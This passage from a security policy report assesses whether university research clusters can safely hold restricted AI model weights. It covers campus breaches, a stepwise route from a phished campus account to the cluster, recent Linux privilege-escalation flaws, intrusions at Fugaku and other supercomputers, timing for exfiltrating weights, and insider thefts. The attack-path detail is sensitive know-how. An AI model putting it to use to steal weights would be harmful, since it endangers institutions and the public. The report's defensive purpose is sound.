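The university had not confirmed in any of the nine cases above that anyone took research files from a protected environment. That could mean that research environments are harder to enter, that criminals get what they want from personal records and don't look further, or that research thefts happen and the public doesn't hear of them.

Disclosure law makes the last possibility hard to rule out. Copenhagen reported its breach to the Danish data protection authority because European law requires organisations to report most breaches of personal data, and Liverpool told the British regulator. American states have their own laws on notifying people whose information has leaked. A file of model weights usually contains no personal data, such as addresses or identity numbers, so its theft would not normally trigger these laws, and a university that discovered the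 theft could have no general duty to tell the public.

Attackers also differ in how much they reveal. BYOD lists its victims on a website, while a state that has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it. According to prosecutors, the Mabna group had been operating for more than four years when the charges became public. For universities, as for AI companies, having no record of research theft is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

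Companies and governments suffer break-ins too. Greig reports figures from the security firm Halcyon showing that ransomware groups claimed 2,766 attacks on organisations in 122 countries from July to September 2026. The ransomware group Qilin has claimed an attack on the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. A breach at a university doesn't show that the weights would be safer elsewhere, and a steward should judge its own record by the same standard.

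A breach also does little to distinguish one university from another. DSIT's 98% is 48 institutions out of 49, so knowing that an applicant has had some kind of attack tells a steward almost nothing. If an applicant reports no attacks, the most likely explanation is that it isn't looking for them.

How far the attackers got is much more informative. If a major ransomware group has taken over a university's central accounts, those accounts did not meet SL3 at the time, and neither did any research machine that trusted them. The absence of a takeover doesn't show that the accounts met SL3, because it may be that no capable group has tried.

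### From a campus account to a research machine

Attackers sometimes go after research supercomputers directly, but an intrusion that starts in an administrative office can also end at a lab's files. Many universities give each person one account for email, course pages and payroll, and the research cluster often accepts the same account. Administrators control these accounts through a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory. An attacker could use that arrangement as follows:

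1. The attacker obtains an employee's password, perhaps with a fake login page.
2. Inside the network, the attacker exploits a software flaw or a poorly protected administrator's account to gain control of the directory.
3. The attacker resets an approved researcher's password, or adds another account to the group that may read the weights.
4. The attacker logs in to the cluster under that name and copies the file.

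In the last step, the cluster works as its designers intended, because the login is valid and the account is approved. Oregon State's access group for AlphaFold 3, for example, is only as safe as the system that controls its membership.

A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, makes it harder for an attacker to get in. It doesn't always help after that, because an attacker who controls the login system may be able to register a new phone. Of 53 education organizations that told Sophos their attacks began with stolen login details, 98% had some form of second check, though some may have used it on only part of their systems.

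If the university copies the cluster's files to a campus backup server every night, anyone who controls that server can read the weights without breaking into the cluster, unless the lab has encrypted them with a key kept elsewhere. Researchers who save a copy to OneDrive or Box create the same problem.

For a steward, the most important part of Michigan State's statement is therefore its claim that the evidence did not point to a successful compromise of its central Active Directory. At Vanderbilt, BYOD's claim about the domain controller matters more than its claim about Social Security numbers. Four days before that attack, Vanderbilt had announced a plan to put enterprise and research computing under one organisation. Such a merger can give a research cluster better security staff, but if the enterprise and research systems also end up sharing administrator accounts, an attacker who steals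 one account could get into both.

A lab can stop a breach elsewhere in the university from spreading to the research machine by giving the machine its own administrators and separate accounts that they use for nothing else. An intruder could still take over an approved researcher's laptop and wait for the researcher to log in, but would have to target that particular person.

### Questions for the university

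Most of the useful information is unpublished, so a steward should ask the people who handled the incidents and offer to keep their answers confidential.

- Has an intruder gained control of central accounts, backups or administrators' machines in the past five years? One such incident need not disqualify a university that can explain it. An answer that covers only the incidents already in the news should count heavily against it.
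- How did the intruder get in, how long did they stay, and who noticed? Five days after an attack, as at Liverpool, an incomplete answer is normal. After six months, it suggests that the university lacks the logs or the skills to find out. It is also a bad sign if the university learned of the break-in from the attacker's website.
- What supports the statement that nobody touched research files? "We have no evidence of access" means little if the university kept no record of who opened those files, or if the intruder could have deleted it. A good answer refers to logs on a separate machine, outside the intruder's reach.
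- Did investigators look for stolen research at all? A university may have examined only personal data, because the law required it to. If so, it can't offer the incident as proof that its research was safe.
- What has changed since then, and where? If attackers came in through a test system, the university should have checked its other test systems for real data. A second intrusion by the same route should count heavily against it.
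- How would the university reach the steward during an attack? Vanderbilt acknowledged that its response had disrupted normal communications, as *Vanderbilt University reels following ransomware attack claimed by BYOD group* (2026) reports. Copenhagen took three days to go public and held back the news about PIN codes until it had changed them. That delay made sense for a public notice, but a steward needs a private call on the first day, and a university that can't name who would make it isn't ready.

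Phishing emails that staff reported and deleted should not count against a university, and a breach at an outside supplier should count for little unless the supplier also handles logins or research storage. In 2026, for example, ShinyHunters took around 275 million records from more than 8,000 institutions by attacking Canvas, a teaching platform. Marking down every Canvas customer would leave a steward with few universities to choose from.

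If a university is still investigating an intrusion, the steward should wait before sending it weights. A university that doesn't yet know whether intruders controlled its central accounts can't promise that they are gone, and the intruders might get the new weights as soon as they arrive. The steward need not wait if the weights will be kept on a machine that shares no accounts, backups or network with the rest of the campus, but it should check that separation itself.

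## Checking the shared cluster

A shared cluster may have hundreds of users, and it usually relies on file permissions, the settings that determine who may open each file, to keep them out of each other's files. In the spring of 2026, three flaws in Linux, the operating system on nearly all research clusters, let ordinary users bypass those permissions. Before sending weights to a cluster, a steward should find out where copies will end up and how many will have no protection besides permissions.

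### How a cluster controls access

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a cluster into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this guidance as SP 800-223. Users log in and transfer files in the access zone. Their calculations run in the high-performance computing zone, on computers called compute nodes. Files are kept in the data storage zone, and administrators run the system from the management zone. An intruder in the management zone can usually change every other machine, so a steward should ask what can connect to that zone.

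Every file on a Linux machine has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these permissions whenever a program opens the file. The administrator's account, root, can open any file regardless of its permissions. In a privilege escalation, an ordinary user gains root's powers and so gets access to every file the machine can reach.

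### Where the weights go

A researcher usually downloads the weights to a login node or a file-transfer machine. Many Linux systems let every user read a new file unless its owner or directory restricts access, so weights saved in an open project directory may be readable by everyone on the cluster from the start. Download tools can also leave extra copies. Hugging Face's standard tool keeps files in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, so a researcher who then copies the weights to a project directory has two copies to protect. The same folder may contain the researcher's Hugging Face access token, and anyone who steals it may be able to download the weights again under the researcher's name.

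The file then sits on shared storage, which most clusters connect to every node so that a job can run anywhere. Other members of the lab can read it if the group permissions allow, and so can the centre's administrators. On many clusters, the storage servers accept whatever user identity the requesting node reports. Someone who becomes root on one compute node can then pose as an approved researcher and read the weights, even if the lab has never used that node. Disk encryption protects the weights only if someone steals a disk, because the storage system decrypts the file for every request it accepts.

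To run the model, the researcher submits a job to the scheduler, a program that assigns work to nodes. Many centres run several users' jobs on one node to avoid wasting capacity, and rely on the node's kernel to keep them apart. Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, share that kernel too. Jobs often copy a large model to the node's disk to load it faster, and if a job crashes before deleting the copy, it may still be there when the next user's job runs. A lab can reduce these risks by reserving whole nodes, and the centre can wipe each node between users.

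The job next loads the weights, normally unencrypted, into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. The operating system and the GPU's driver keep other users' programs out, but anyone with root access can inspect the running job or change the program that loads the model so that it saves another copy. A lab that encrypts the weights with its own key therefore protects them in storage but not during a job. Encryption is still worthwhile, because an intruder would have to steal the key or be on the node while it runs the job.

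Research also creates new copies of the weights. A fine-tuning run periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the altered weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. Researchers also convert models to other formats or compress them, and some systems write a crashed program's memory, which can include the weights, to disk. Each of these files has its own permissions. A student who loosens a checkpoint's permissions so that a colleague can help with a bug may forget to restore them.

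Finally, the centre may take snapshots, which record all files as they were at a given moment, and send backups to another site. Whoever runs that site, which may be an outside company, can read any unencrypted backups. Snapshots and backups also remain after the lab deletes its files. If the centre keeps backups for 90 days, a copy of the weights may remain for that long after the lab deletes them on the steward's orders. The simplest solution is to exclude the original weights from backups, since the steward can send them again.

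### What NIST's controls cover

SP 800-234 (NIST, 2026) is a more detailed companion to NIST's general advice on clusters. It adapts 60 security controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. NIST calls it an overlay because it adds guidance for clusters to an existing set of controls. The final version came out on 4 May, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page, five days after the first of the spring's Linux flaws became public.

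The overlay gives a steward and a computing centre a common list to work through. They need one because institutions often work in isolation and consider some security information too sensitive to share (Guo, *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, 2024). Centres also run different applications under different compliance rules, so two centres can follow good practice and still protect a file very differently.

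But meeting the overlay isn't enough for the more dangerous models. NIST built it on the "moderate" baseline, which the US government uses for systems whose failure would do serious harm. The "high" baseline covers severe or catastrophic harm, which better describes what a leaked guide to biological weapons could do. NIST also describes the overlay as "performance-conscious" and as a foundation that organisations can adapt to their own needs. That suits a centre whose users want results quickly, but a steward may need controls that make a cluster slower and more awkward to use.

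### Three Linux flaws in two weeks

The first of the spring's flaws, Copy Fail, became public on 29 April 2026. It affected most versions of Linux released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Within 24 hours someone had published a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack, and by 30 April there were reports of real attacks. An attacker needed only an ordinary account on the machine, according to OSG's *IMPORTANT Linux Kernel Copy Fail LPE Vulnerability* (2026), a warning to the American research sites that share computing power through OSG.

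Some universities acted within hours. The University of Michigan's *"Copy Fail" Linux Privilege Escalation* notice describes emergency work on its research clusters overnight into 30 April. Osaka University's *Emergency Maintenance of SQUID and OCTOPUS* (2026) reports that the university forced users off the login nodes of its two supercomputers. It had a stopgap in place on those nodes by 6 p.m. on 30 April and on the compute nodes by 1 p.m. on 1 May. The stopgap restricted some encryption functions, so Osaka warned that certain applications might not work properly until an official patch arrived.

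EGI (2026), a federation of research computing centres based in Europe, gave its sites until 13 May to install a patch, apply a stopgap or switch off the affected services. Sites that failed to act risked suspension. Before that deadline, EGI warned of another flaw that allowed the same kind of attack and also had an easy public exploit. On 13 May it announced yet another flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
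|---|---|
| 23 March | The Linux security team receives a private report of Copy Fail |
| 1 April | Developers add a fix to the main Linux source code |
| 29 April | Copy Fail becomes public; Michigan starts emergency work |
| 30 April | A public exploit is available; EGI issues its first warning; Osaka protects its login nodes |
| 1 May | Osaka protects its compute nodes |
| 8 May | EGI warns of a similar flaw; some Linux distributions have no patch yet |
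| 13 May | EGI's deadline for Copy Fail passes; EGI warns of another similar flaw |
| 16 May | EGI's deadline for the flaw announced on 8 May passes |
| 21 May | EGI's deadline for the flaw announced on 13 May passes |

These dates give a rough measure of how long an ordinary user could have gained root access. Each EGI deadline fell at the very start of the day. A centre that met every deadline at the last moment would have left Copy Fail open for 14 days and the other two flaws for eight days each. Those periods overlap, so the cluster would have been vulnerable for 22 days in a row, from 29 April to 21 May.

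The stopgap for the flaw of 8 May could shorten this to 17 days, because EGI prescribed the same stopgap for the flaw of 13 May. A centre that had patched the first flaw instead would have had to act again for the second. Osaka needed about two days for Copy Fail, and it is reasonable to hold other universities to that standard.

The 22 days cover only the period when the attack took little skill. Anyone who had found Copy Fail independently could have used it any time since 2017. An expert who noticed the fix in the public source code on 1 April could have used it for four weeks before the disclosure. A centre that never patched its machines is still exposed.

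EGI also concluded that the published severity score for Copy Fail was too low for its own systems, because an attack on them could do damage beyond the flawed component. This could happen, for example, on a cluster whose storage relies on every node to identify users.

A centre that patched late will struggle to prove that nobody used the flaw. UCLA warned that examining the disks might reveal nothing, since the attack alters only the machine's memory. OSG advised centres to check their accounts and look for hidden software afterwards, and to limit ordinary users' access until they had a fix. A steward should insist on limiting access. Shutting users out for two days loses some computing time, but a centre that stays open risks every file on the cluster.

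During those weeks, an amateur with one stolen password and a downloaded program could have read any file on an unpatched cluster. A cluster that relies on file permissions alone therefore can't be relied on to meet even SL1 throughout the year. The danger is greatest where people authorized to read the weights share machines or storage with people who aren't. If everyone with an account is already authorized to read the weights, root access gives them much less, although they could still use it to tamper with the logs.

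### Break-ins at research computing centres

In May 2020, attackers broke into research supercomputers in several European countries using stolen passwords and SSH keys, which are files used instead of passwords to log in to remote computers. EGI's security team reported that one group was moving from one centre to another and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, was offline for more than a week, and its users had to replace their passwords and keys.

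In 2021, attackers also broke into a University of Tokyo server that held login records. *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), a notice from the university's computing centre (東京大学情報基盤センター), reports that the attackers had administrator access from 15 September to 5 October. They may have taken about 400 user IDs with encrypted passwords. The server belonged to HPCI, a network that connects supercomputers at Japanese universities and research institutes, so the passwords mattered to other institutions too.

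In late May 2026, intruders got into parts of Lengau, a South African national supercomputer unveiled in 2016, and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes the science minister, who told parliament that the cause was "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Manufacturers no longer fully supported some components. The minister did not identify the vulnerabilities, so we have no basis for linking the break-in to the Linux flaws of that spring.

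Cryptocurrency miners want processing power and may never look at the files. They are fairly easy to notice because their programs keep processors busy. A thief who copies one file and leaves doesn't create that load, so a centre that finds miners quickly may still miss a theft of weights.

The University of Tokyo disclosed another break-in on 10 March 2026, this time to a single laboratory's research server. According to AcademicJobs' *Deciphering the University of Tokyo Research Server Intrusion*, the attackers broke into an outside server used by a research partner, then logged in to the lab's server with that person's stolen credentials. Tokyo's network monitoring detected unusual traffic when the attackers tried to reach other machines. The server mostly processed public data, and the university found no sign of a leak.

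This case most closely resembles a small lab with its own copy of restricted weights. The lab's server accepted a valid login, and its security depended on a computer the university didn't run. The attackers revealed themselves by trying to spread. If they had wanted only a one-gigabyte model on that server, they might have had no reason to spread.

### The attack on Fugaku

The most informative case is Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe run by RIKEN, a government-backed Japanese research institute. According to Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026), the company that maintains Fugaku's operations system noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November 2026. Intruders had entered through a public web page that displayed the machine's operating status. From there they reached the internal network RIKEN uses to run Fugaku and took control of several servers.

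RIKEN described its response in its first statement, reported in 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). It confirmed the intrusion at 4:33 p.m. on 13 November and isolated the system the intruders had used at 10:07 p.m. At 4:30 the next morning, it shut Fugaku down and blocked outside access. It replaced its administrative keys that evening, and on 15 November it emailed users, stopped all jobs and cancelled everyone's login keys. Japan's science minister later revealed that the intruders had taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026).

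RIKEN initially listed fixing an exploited software flaw as its top remedy. On 3 December it gave a science ministry committee a different explanation. According to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026), the attackers had exploited a combination of individual settings, so patches alone would not have kept them out. RIKEN now plans to separate its public services from its management network. A steward who asks only whether a cluster is fully patched would miss this kind of weakness.

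On 5 November, five days before the intrusion began, the Japanese government's cybersecurity office warned organisations that attackers appeared to be scanning public websites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI. It asked them to check which parts of their systems were visible from the internet. RIKEN has not said whether Fugaku's attackers used AI.

Once inside, the intruders went through some users' home directories and collected 430 credentials for other systems. Of these, 233 were SSH keys with no passphrase, so a thief could use them without entering a password. The RIKEN Center for Computational Science's security white paper, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」 セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), had made users responsible for managing their own data, accounts and credentials. Because so many of the stolen keys were unprotected, a steward shouldn't rely on researchers to secure their own files without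 checking that they have done so.

RIKEN also listed users' research files among the data that might be affected, but by 3 December it had found no concrete evidence that research results had leaked. The key theft is still a strong warning about weights, because researchers keep both in the same home directories. Intruders who could search those directories for keys could probably have read a weights file there too.

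The intruders then tried some of the keys on other systems. RIKEN has not named them or reported whether the attempts did any damage. Kyoto University turned on multi-factor authentication, a second login check, to stop anyone from entering its supercomputer with keys stolen from Fugaku. It made the decision the day the breach came to light, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia.

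Fugaku and Lengau are national centres with more users and more public services than a campus cluster, and they are more attractive to attackers. They may also have more security staff, although RIKEN acknowledged that it spends little on security compared with Fugaku's electricity and other running costs. Break-ins at such centres therefore don't show how often typical campus clusters are broken into.

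National computing centres matter to a campus's security because the same researchers use both. A doctoral student may prepare a calculation on a university cluster, run it at a national centre and keep keys in each place for logging in to the other. Even if the university protects its own machines well, someone who stole the student's key elsewhere can still get in. The national centre can't fix this alone. RIKEN could cancel the keys that opened Fugaku, but only the other institutions could stop accepting the keys that users had stored on it.

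### How quickly someone could copy the weights

A model's size is roughly its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a thief has to move 1,120 gigabits. That takes 112 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a research cluster.

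With a limit of one megabit per second, an eighth of the limit used in the earlier comparison of large and small models, the same file takes about 13 days to transfer. An intruder who controls a node could compress the model first. Storing each parameter in half a byte usually makes the model slightly worse but reduces the file to 35 gigabytes.

| File | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
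|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model, 1 GB | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters, compressed to 35 GB | 28 seconds | 4 minutes 40 seconds | 3.2 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 140 GB | 112 seconds | 18 minutes 40 seconds | 13 days |

These times hold only if the thief has the whole connection and the disks can keep up with it. A real theft would often take longer, but at the higher speeds the difference would be too small to matter.

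After confirming the attack on Fugaku, RIKEN took five hours and 34 minutes to isolate the intruders' entry point. In that time, a thief could have copied the 140-gigabyte model almost 180 times at 10 gigabits per second. At one megabit per second, the thief could have taken 2.5 gigabytes, still enough to copy the biology model.

The intruders were active from 10 November, so they had at most just under four days before RIKEN isolated the system. Under the one-megabit limit, they could have moved up to about 42 gigabytes, which isn't enough for the full model but could be enough for the compressed version. In the 2021 attack on Tokyo's server, the intruders had about 20 days, long enough to take all 140 gigabytes at the same speed.

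A strict limit helps only if someone is monitoring the connection and has the authority to cut it, including at night. The limit also has to cover every machine that can read the file. Otherwise, an intruder could copy the weights to a node with a faster connection and send them out from there.

Few shared clusters could adopt such a limit for everyone. Genomics and climate researchers move terabytes of results, and a single terabyte would take three months at one megabit per second. A lab could accept the limit on a few separate machines, because researchers working on a model mostly need to export text, charts and small tables. This is another reason to move the weights off the general cluster, and one reason universities build secure enclaves, which are separately administered environments for sensitive files.

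### Findings that should rule a cluster out

Almost every cluster will have some weaknesses, and a lab can fix many of them by changing permissions or deleting old copies. The following problems are more serious because they could let someone take the weights without the lab being able to prevent it, or perhaps even find out. If a cluster has any of them, a steward should not send restricted weights until the centre has fixed it.

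- The centre left users logged in to unpatched machines for weeks in April and May 2026. Two days is an acceptable delay for a flaw with a public exploit. A centre that took longer but closed its machines to users in the meantime also passes.
- Any machine that can reach the weights runs software that no longer receives security updates. The next Linux flaw may never get a patch there, and a plan to replace the machine next year doesn't protect the file this year.
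- A public web page, or any other service open to the internet, can connect to the management network. The centre should test this from the outside, since RIKEN's problem came from a combination of settings that staff might have missed if they checked each one separately.
- A stolen SSH key is enough to log in. The centre should require a second check from everyone, including outside collaborators and people who connect from other supercomputers.
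- Root on any compute node can read the lab's storage, and people without permission to use the weights can run jobs on those nodes. This rules out most ordinary shared clusters for a model that needs SL3, because the next privilege-escalation flaw would give every user access. For a model that needs only SL2, a steward might accept it if the lab encrypts the stored weights, reserves whole nodes and agrees to stop work as soon as a new flaw becomes public.
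- The centre can't list the places where copies end up. If nobody knows whether snapshots or backups include the lab's directory, the lab can't honestly promise to delete the weights.
- Nobody could reconstruct a theft. The centre needs tamper-proof records of who opened the file and how much data left the cluster. It should be able to produce last month's records on request, and someone should be responsible for reading them.

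## Controlling access as students and staff come and go

A cluster can limit access to a list of approved users, but someone has to keep that list correct. In a university lab this takes constant work, because most members come for their own training and then leave. A student approved to use the weights in the first year of an agreement may be working for a company by the third.

### Who works in a lab, and for how long

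The AAU, an association of leading North American research universities, has found that most people employed on research projects are undergraduates, graduate students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Professors are a small share. In *Research groups*, a 2015 study of 398 life-science groups in Britain, the average group had 7.3 people, including 3.0 doctoral students and 2.1 postdocs, and the largest had 31.

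Doctoral students stay longest. People who earned US doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years in computer science and 5.8 years in biology, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. These figures exclude students who quit. Postdocs leave sooner. In *How well did prior postdoctoral appointments prepare PhDs for their careers?*, Zhou surveyed 1,465 former postdocs and found an average stay of 37.3 months in the life and health sciences and 27.0 months in engineering, mathematics and computer science.

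People sometimes change job titles without leaving. Stanford limits postdoc appointments to five years, but according to *Postdocs at Stanford*, a guide from the university's postdoc association (SURPAS), people often stay another year or two as research staff and do the same work.

Visitors and undergraduates may stay for only a summer or a term, and an outside co-author may never work on site. These people are easy to lose track of. If the university doesn't pay them, its payroll office has no leaving date to pass on to the computing centre.

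### Forty people in five years

Suppose a lab has 15 members who stay three years on average. To remain the same size, it has to replace five people every year. If every member had access to the weights, 40 people could use them over a five-year agreement, counting the original 15 and 25 newcomers. Twenty-five of those people would leave during the agreement, and someone would have to remember to remove each person's access.

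Suppose the agreement gives access to three named people, who also stay three years on average. One leaves and is replaced each year, so eight people have access over the five years and five of them leave.

The lab can reduce the number further by choosing people who will stay longer. If it names the professor, a new doctoral student and a computer science postdoc, only the postdoc is likely to be replaced. If each postdoc stays 27 months, three would hold the position in turn, for a total of five people and two departures. But a new student may not yet know enough to do the work.

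These totals exclude the cluster's administrators, who can also read the file and may change jobs too. The steward should also have their names.

### Accounts that stay open

Auditors regularly test how quickly universities remove access when people leave. The audits described here cover administrative and campus-wide systems, so they don't measure the failure rate for research clusters. They are still relevant because a cluster that accepts campus accounts depends on the same offices to report departures.

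The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *University of Illinois Financial Audit for the Year Ended June 30, 2025* (2026) covers 60 departures of people who had access to the university's electronic health records. In 12 cases, human resources told the IT security team late, partly because the person's department had been late in telling human resources. In eight cases, the person's access ended between two and 106 days late. A year earlier, the office had found late removals in 25 of 60 cases.

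If the example lab matched Illinois's rate in the later audit, three or four of the 25 people who leave would keep their access too long. With three named users and five departures, the expected number would be below one. At the earlier rate, it would be about ten of the 25, or two of the five.

Some delays are deliberate. The Florida Auditor General found that a public university took an average of 38 days to process the departures of 284 temporary employees, compared with eight days for 53 other employees. Managers said they might wait up to a year with temporary staff and adjunct professors, to avoid repeating the paperwork if someone came back. Waiting may be sensible for a teaching assistant's email account, but it makes no sense for restricted weights, because so few people have access that approving one of them again takes little work.

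A university can also close an account and still leave some of its permissions in place. UT San Antonio's *Offboarding Audit* (2026) found that the university let former employees stay in up to 16 security groups, lists that determine what an account can open. No current policy specified which groups they could stay in, and five of the 16 had no description. Three former staff members' accounts were in groups that the auditors considered inappropriate. The directory didn't record changes to accounts, so nobody could establish when or why they had been added to those groups.

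The same auditors found eight former employees whose cards could still open doors. Normally, the security office cancels a departing employee's card after receiving an automatic report. In these cases, a legal hold or some other condition on the account had blocked the report, and the auditors found no sign that the employees' departments had notified the security office themselves. The university has since cancelled the cards. A lab that relies on a locked room would need to check separately that the cards of people who have left no longer open it.

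Many universities deliberately let graduates keep some accounts. According to published policies collected by Blackwood, who runs a company that sells account-closing software, the University of Connecticut ends graduates' Microsoft 365 access after about 60 days, Wisconsin–Madison ends it after nine months, and Iowa lets them keep email for two years. These accounts don't endanger the weights if the cluster keeps its own list of users. But if the cluster accepts any working campus password from someone in the right group, a graduate could keep reading the weights for months.

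Computing centres run their own checks. UMBC's *Removing Users from HPCF*, which covers a campus cluster in Maryland, says the centre periodically looks for people who have left and "may" remove them. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Deactivating User Access Within 24 Hours for Terminated, Retiring, and Extended Leave* is much stricter, requiring state departments to remove access within 24 hours of a change in someone's employment or role. A lab with three named users can easily meet that deadline.

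### Copies, borrowed logins and unfinished papers

Closing an account doesn't delete a copy that a departing student or employee already has. In San Antonio, the auditors found 18 pieces of equipment still assigned to 14 former employees. Some of it may never have left the department, since the fault lay partly in the records, but a lab has to locate a laptop before it can wipe it. At the University of Texas at Tyler, an audit published by the UT System rated the use of personal computers a high risk. It also found that the main campus had no policy for handling departures.

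A university can require a departing student to return its laptop, but it usually has no right to search the student's personal computer for copied weights. The lab therefore has to prevent copying by keeping the weights on machines from which users can't export them. Asking people on their last day whether they have a copy will reveal only copies they had forgotten about or are willing to admit to.

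Borrowed logins are harder to measure, and none of these audits covered them. A new student with a deadline on Friday and a two-week wait for approval might use the password of a colleague who already has access. A second login check doesn't prevent this if the colleague also shares the code. The log then records everything the student does under the colleague's name. The lab can forbid sharing logins, but fast approvals probably prevent more of it than a rule does.

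Researchers may also need the model after they leave the lab. A postdoc who leaves in June may still have to answer reviewers' questions in November, and the quickest way to do that is to take the model along. The new employer may not be a university. Zhou found that 36% of former postdocs in engineering, mathematics and computer science and 27% in the life and health sciences worked in the private sector. A former lab member who needs one more result should ask a current user to run it, but if they need the model for new work, their new employer should apply to the steward.

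The steward can easily check whether new papers that use the model list former lab members as authors. If one does, the steward can ask who ran the model, when and on which machine. There will usually be an innocent explanation, because papers take months to appear and people keep their credit after they leave. But if the results date from after the person's departure and the lab has no record of the runs, someone may have kept a copy of the weights.

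According to Penn State's *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026), Andrew Read, who heads research at the university, warned that a former student or postdoc who now works at a foreign institution "may create questions that did not exist when the relationship began".

### Insiders at universities and AI companies

The British government's survey counts unauthorised access by staff and students but doesn't describe individual cases. Criminal prosecutions describe a few in detail.

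In December 2019, customs officers at Boston's airport found 21 vials of biological material in a sock in the luggage of Zaosong Zheng, a cancer researcher at a Harvard teaching hospital. Zheng had stolen them from the hospital's lab and, according to prosecutors, planned to continue the research in China and publish it under his own name. He pleaded guilty to lying to the officers. The officers caught a theft that the lab had missed, but a luggage search would not have revealed a model file on a phone.

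John Reece Roth was a professor at the University of Tennessee and headed a research project there. In 2008 a jury convicted him of breaking export-control law by letting two foreign graduate students work with restricted data from a US Air Force drone project and by taking some of the data to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the data was restricted. A lab where the professor alone approves new users has no protection against a case like this, so someone outside the lab should also have to approve them.

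AI companies have the same problem, even though they can pay people to stay and can monitor their computers much more closely. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded hundreds of confidential files about its AI computing systems to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed a later upload that December. According to the indictment, Ding then signed a statement that any company information had been deleted, and Google discovered the earlier uploads only after learning that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, much as someone might use a borrowed login. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

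The Mistral leak is closer to the kind a steward risks by sharing weights with a university. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. Mistral had chosen the customer but had no control over the customer's staff.

These cases can't show whether insider theft is more common at universities or companies, because nobody knows how many thefts went undetected. Ding was a full-time employee and Roth had been at Tennessee for decades, so neither full-time employment nor long service guarantees that someone can be trusted. Frequent departures make it harder for a university to keep its list of users accurate, but a lab with three users may have fewer people to worry about than a company that gives a large engineering team access to its weights.

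### What US research-security programmes require

Since 2021 the US government has been preparing rules under National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) that require universities to protect their research from foreign interference. The rules apply to institutions that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research funding, averaged over three years. In July 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidelines telling funding agencies to make these institutions certify that they run a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, research-security training and export-control training (OSTP, 2024).

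The deadline for universities to comply with NSPM-33 depends on the agency. According to a presentation by the research administrators' society SRAI (2024), agencies had six months to submit their plans, the plans had six more to take effect, and universities then had up to 18 months to comply. That timeline ends in January 2027, which Emory University's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2026) listed in August as the current compliance date. The law firm BakerHostetler warns in *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* that each agency's policy starts its own 18-month period, so a university may have several deadlines. UW–Madison prepared for a certification as early as 1 July 2026.

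With January a month away, universities still don't know exactly what the cybersecurity part requires. The guidelines call for a programme "consistent with" a NIST report on cybersecurity for research, but that report lists helpful resources and sets no pass-or-fail requirements. EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) describes how two organisations tried to fill the gap: EDUCAUSE, an association for university computing, and the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which works on how research grants are administered. A government working group included their proposals in its recommendations, but as of 25 November universities were still waiting for the final requirements.

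Under these proposals, a university would write a plan that explains who is responsible for research cybersecurity, how the university manages risk, and how it might adopt 14 security controls from the National Science Foundation. It would review the plan at least every three years and after any significant incident. The example lab would replace 15 people in three years. Professors applying for federal grants would also attest that their teams understand the plan and will follow it.

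The training rules are further along, but they don't apply to everyone in a lab. Lehigh University explains that, for applications due since 25 May 2026, the National Institutes of Health has required training for each "covered individual" whom the university employs and names on the application. George Mason University tells its researchers that a covered individual is someone who contributes "in a substantive, meaningful way" and whom the funding agency designates as covered. A doctoral student who runs the model every day but isn't named on the application may fall outside the requirement.

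A certified programme is some evidence that a university has competent staff and written procedures. BakerHostetler notes that an inaccurate certification can bring penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so universities have a reason to certify accurately. But the certification covers the whole institution and doesn't establish who can open one lab's model file, or whether former visitors still can. Smaller universities may have no such programme, and a steward shouldn't reject them for that if they can show that they control access to the file well.

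### Screening by nationality or by need

Governments worried about foreign theft often look first at foreign researchers and partners. By October 2026, the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk their federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). A steward might be tempted to go further and refuse access to foreign students, or to any lab that includes them.

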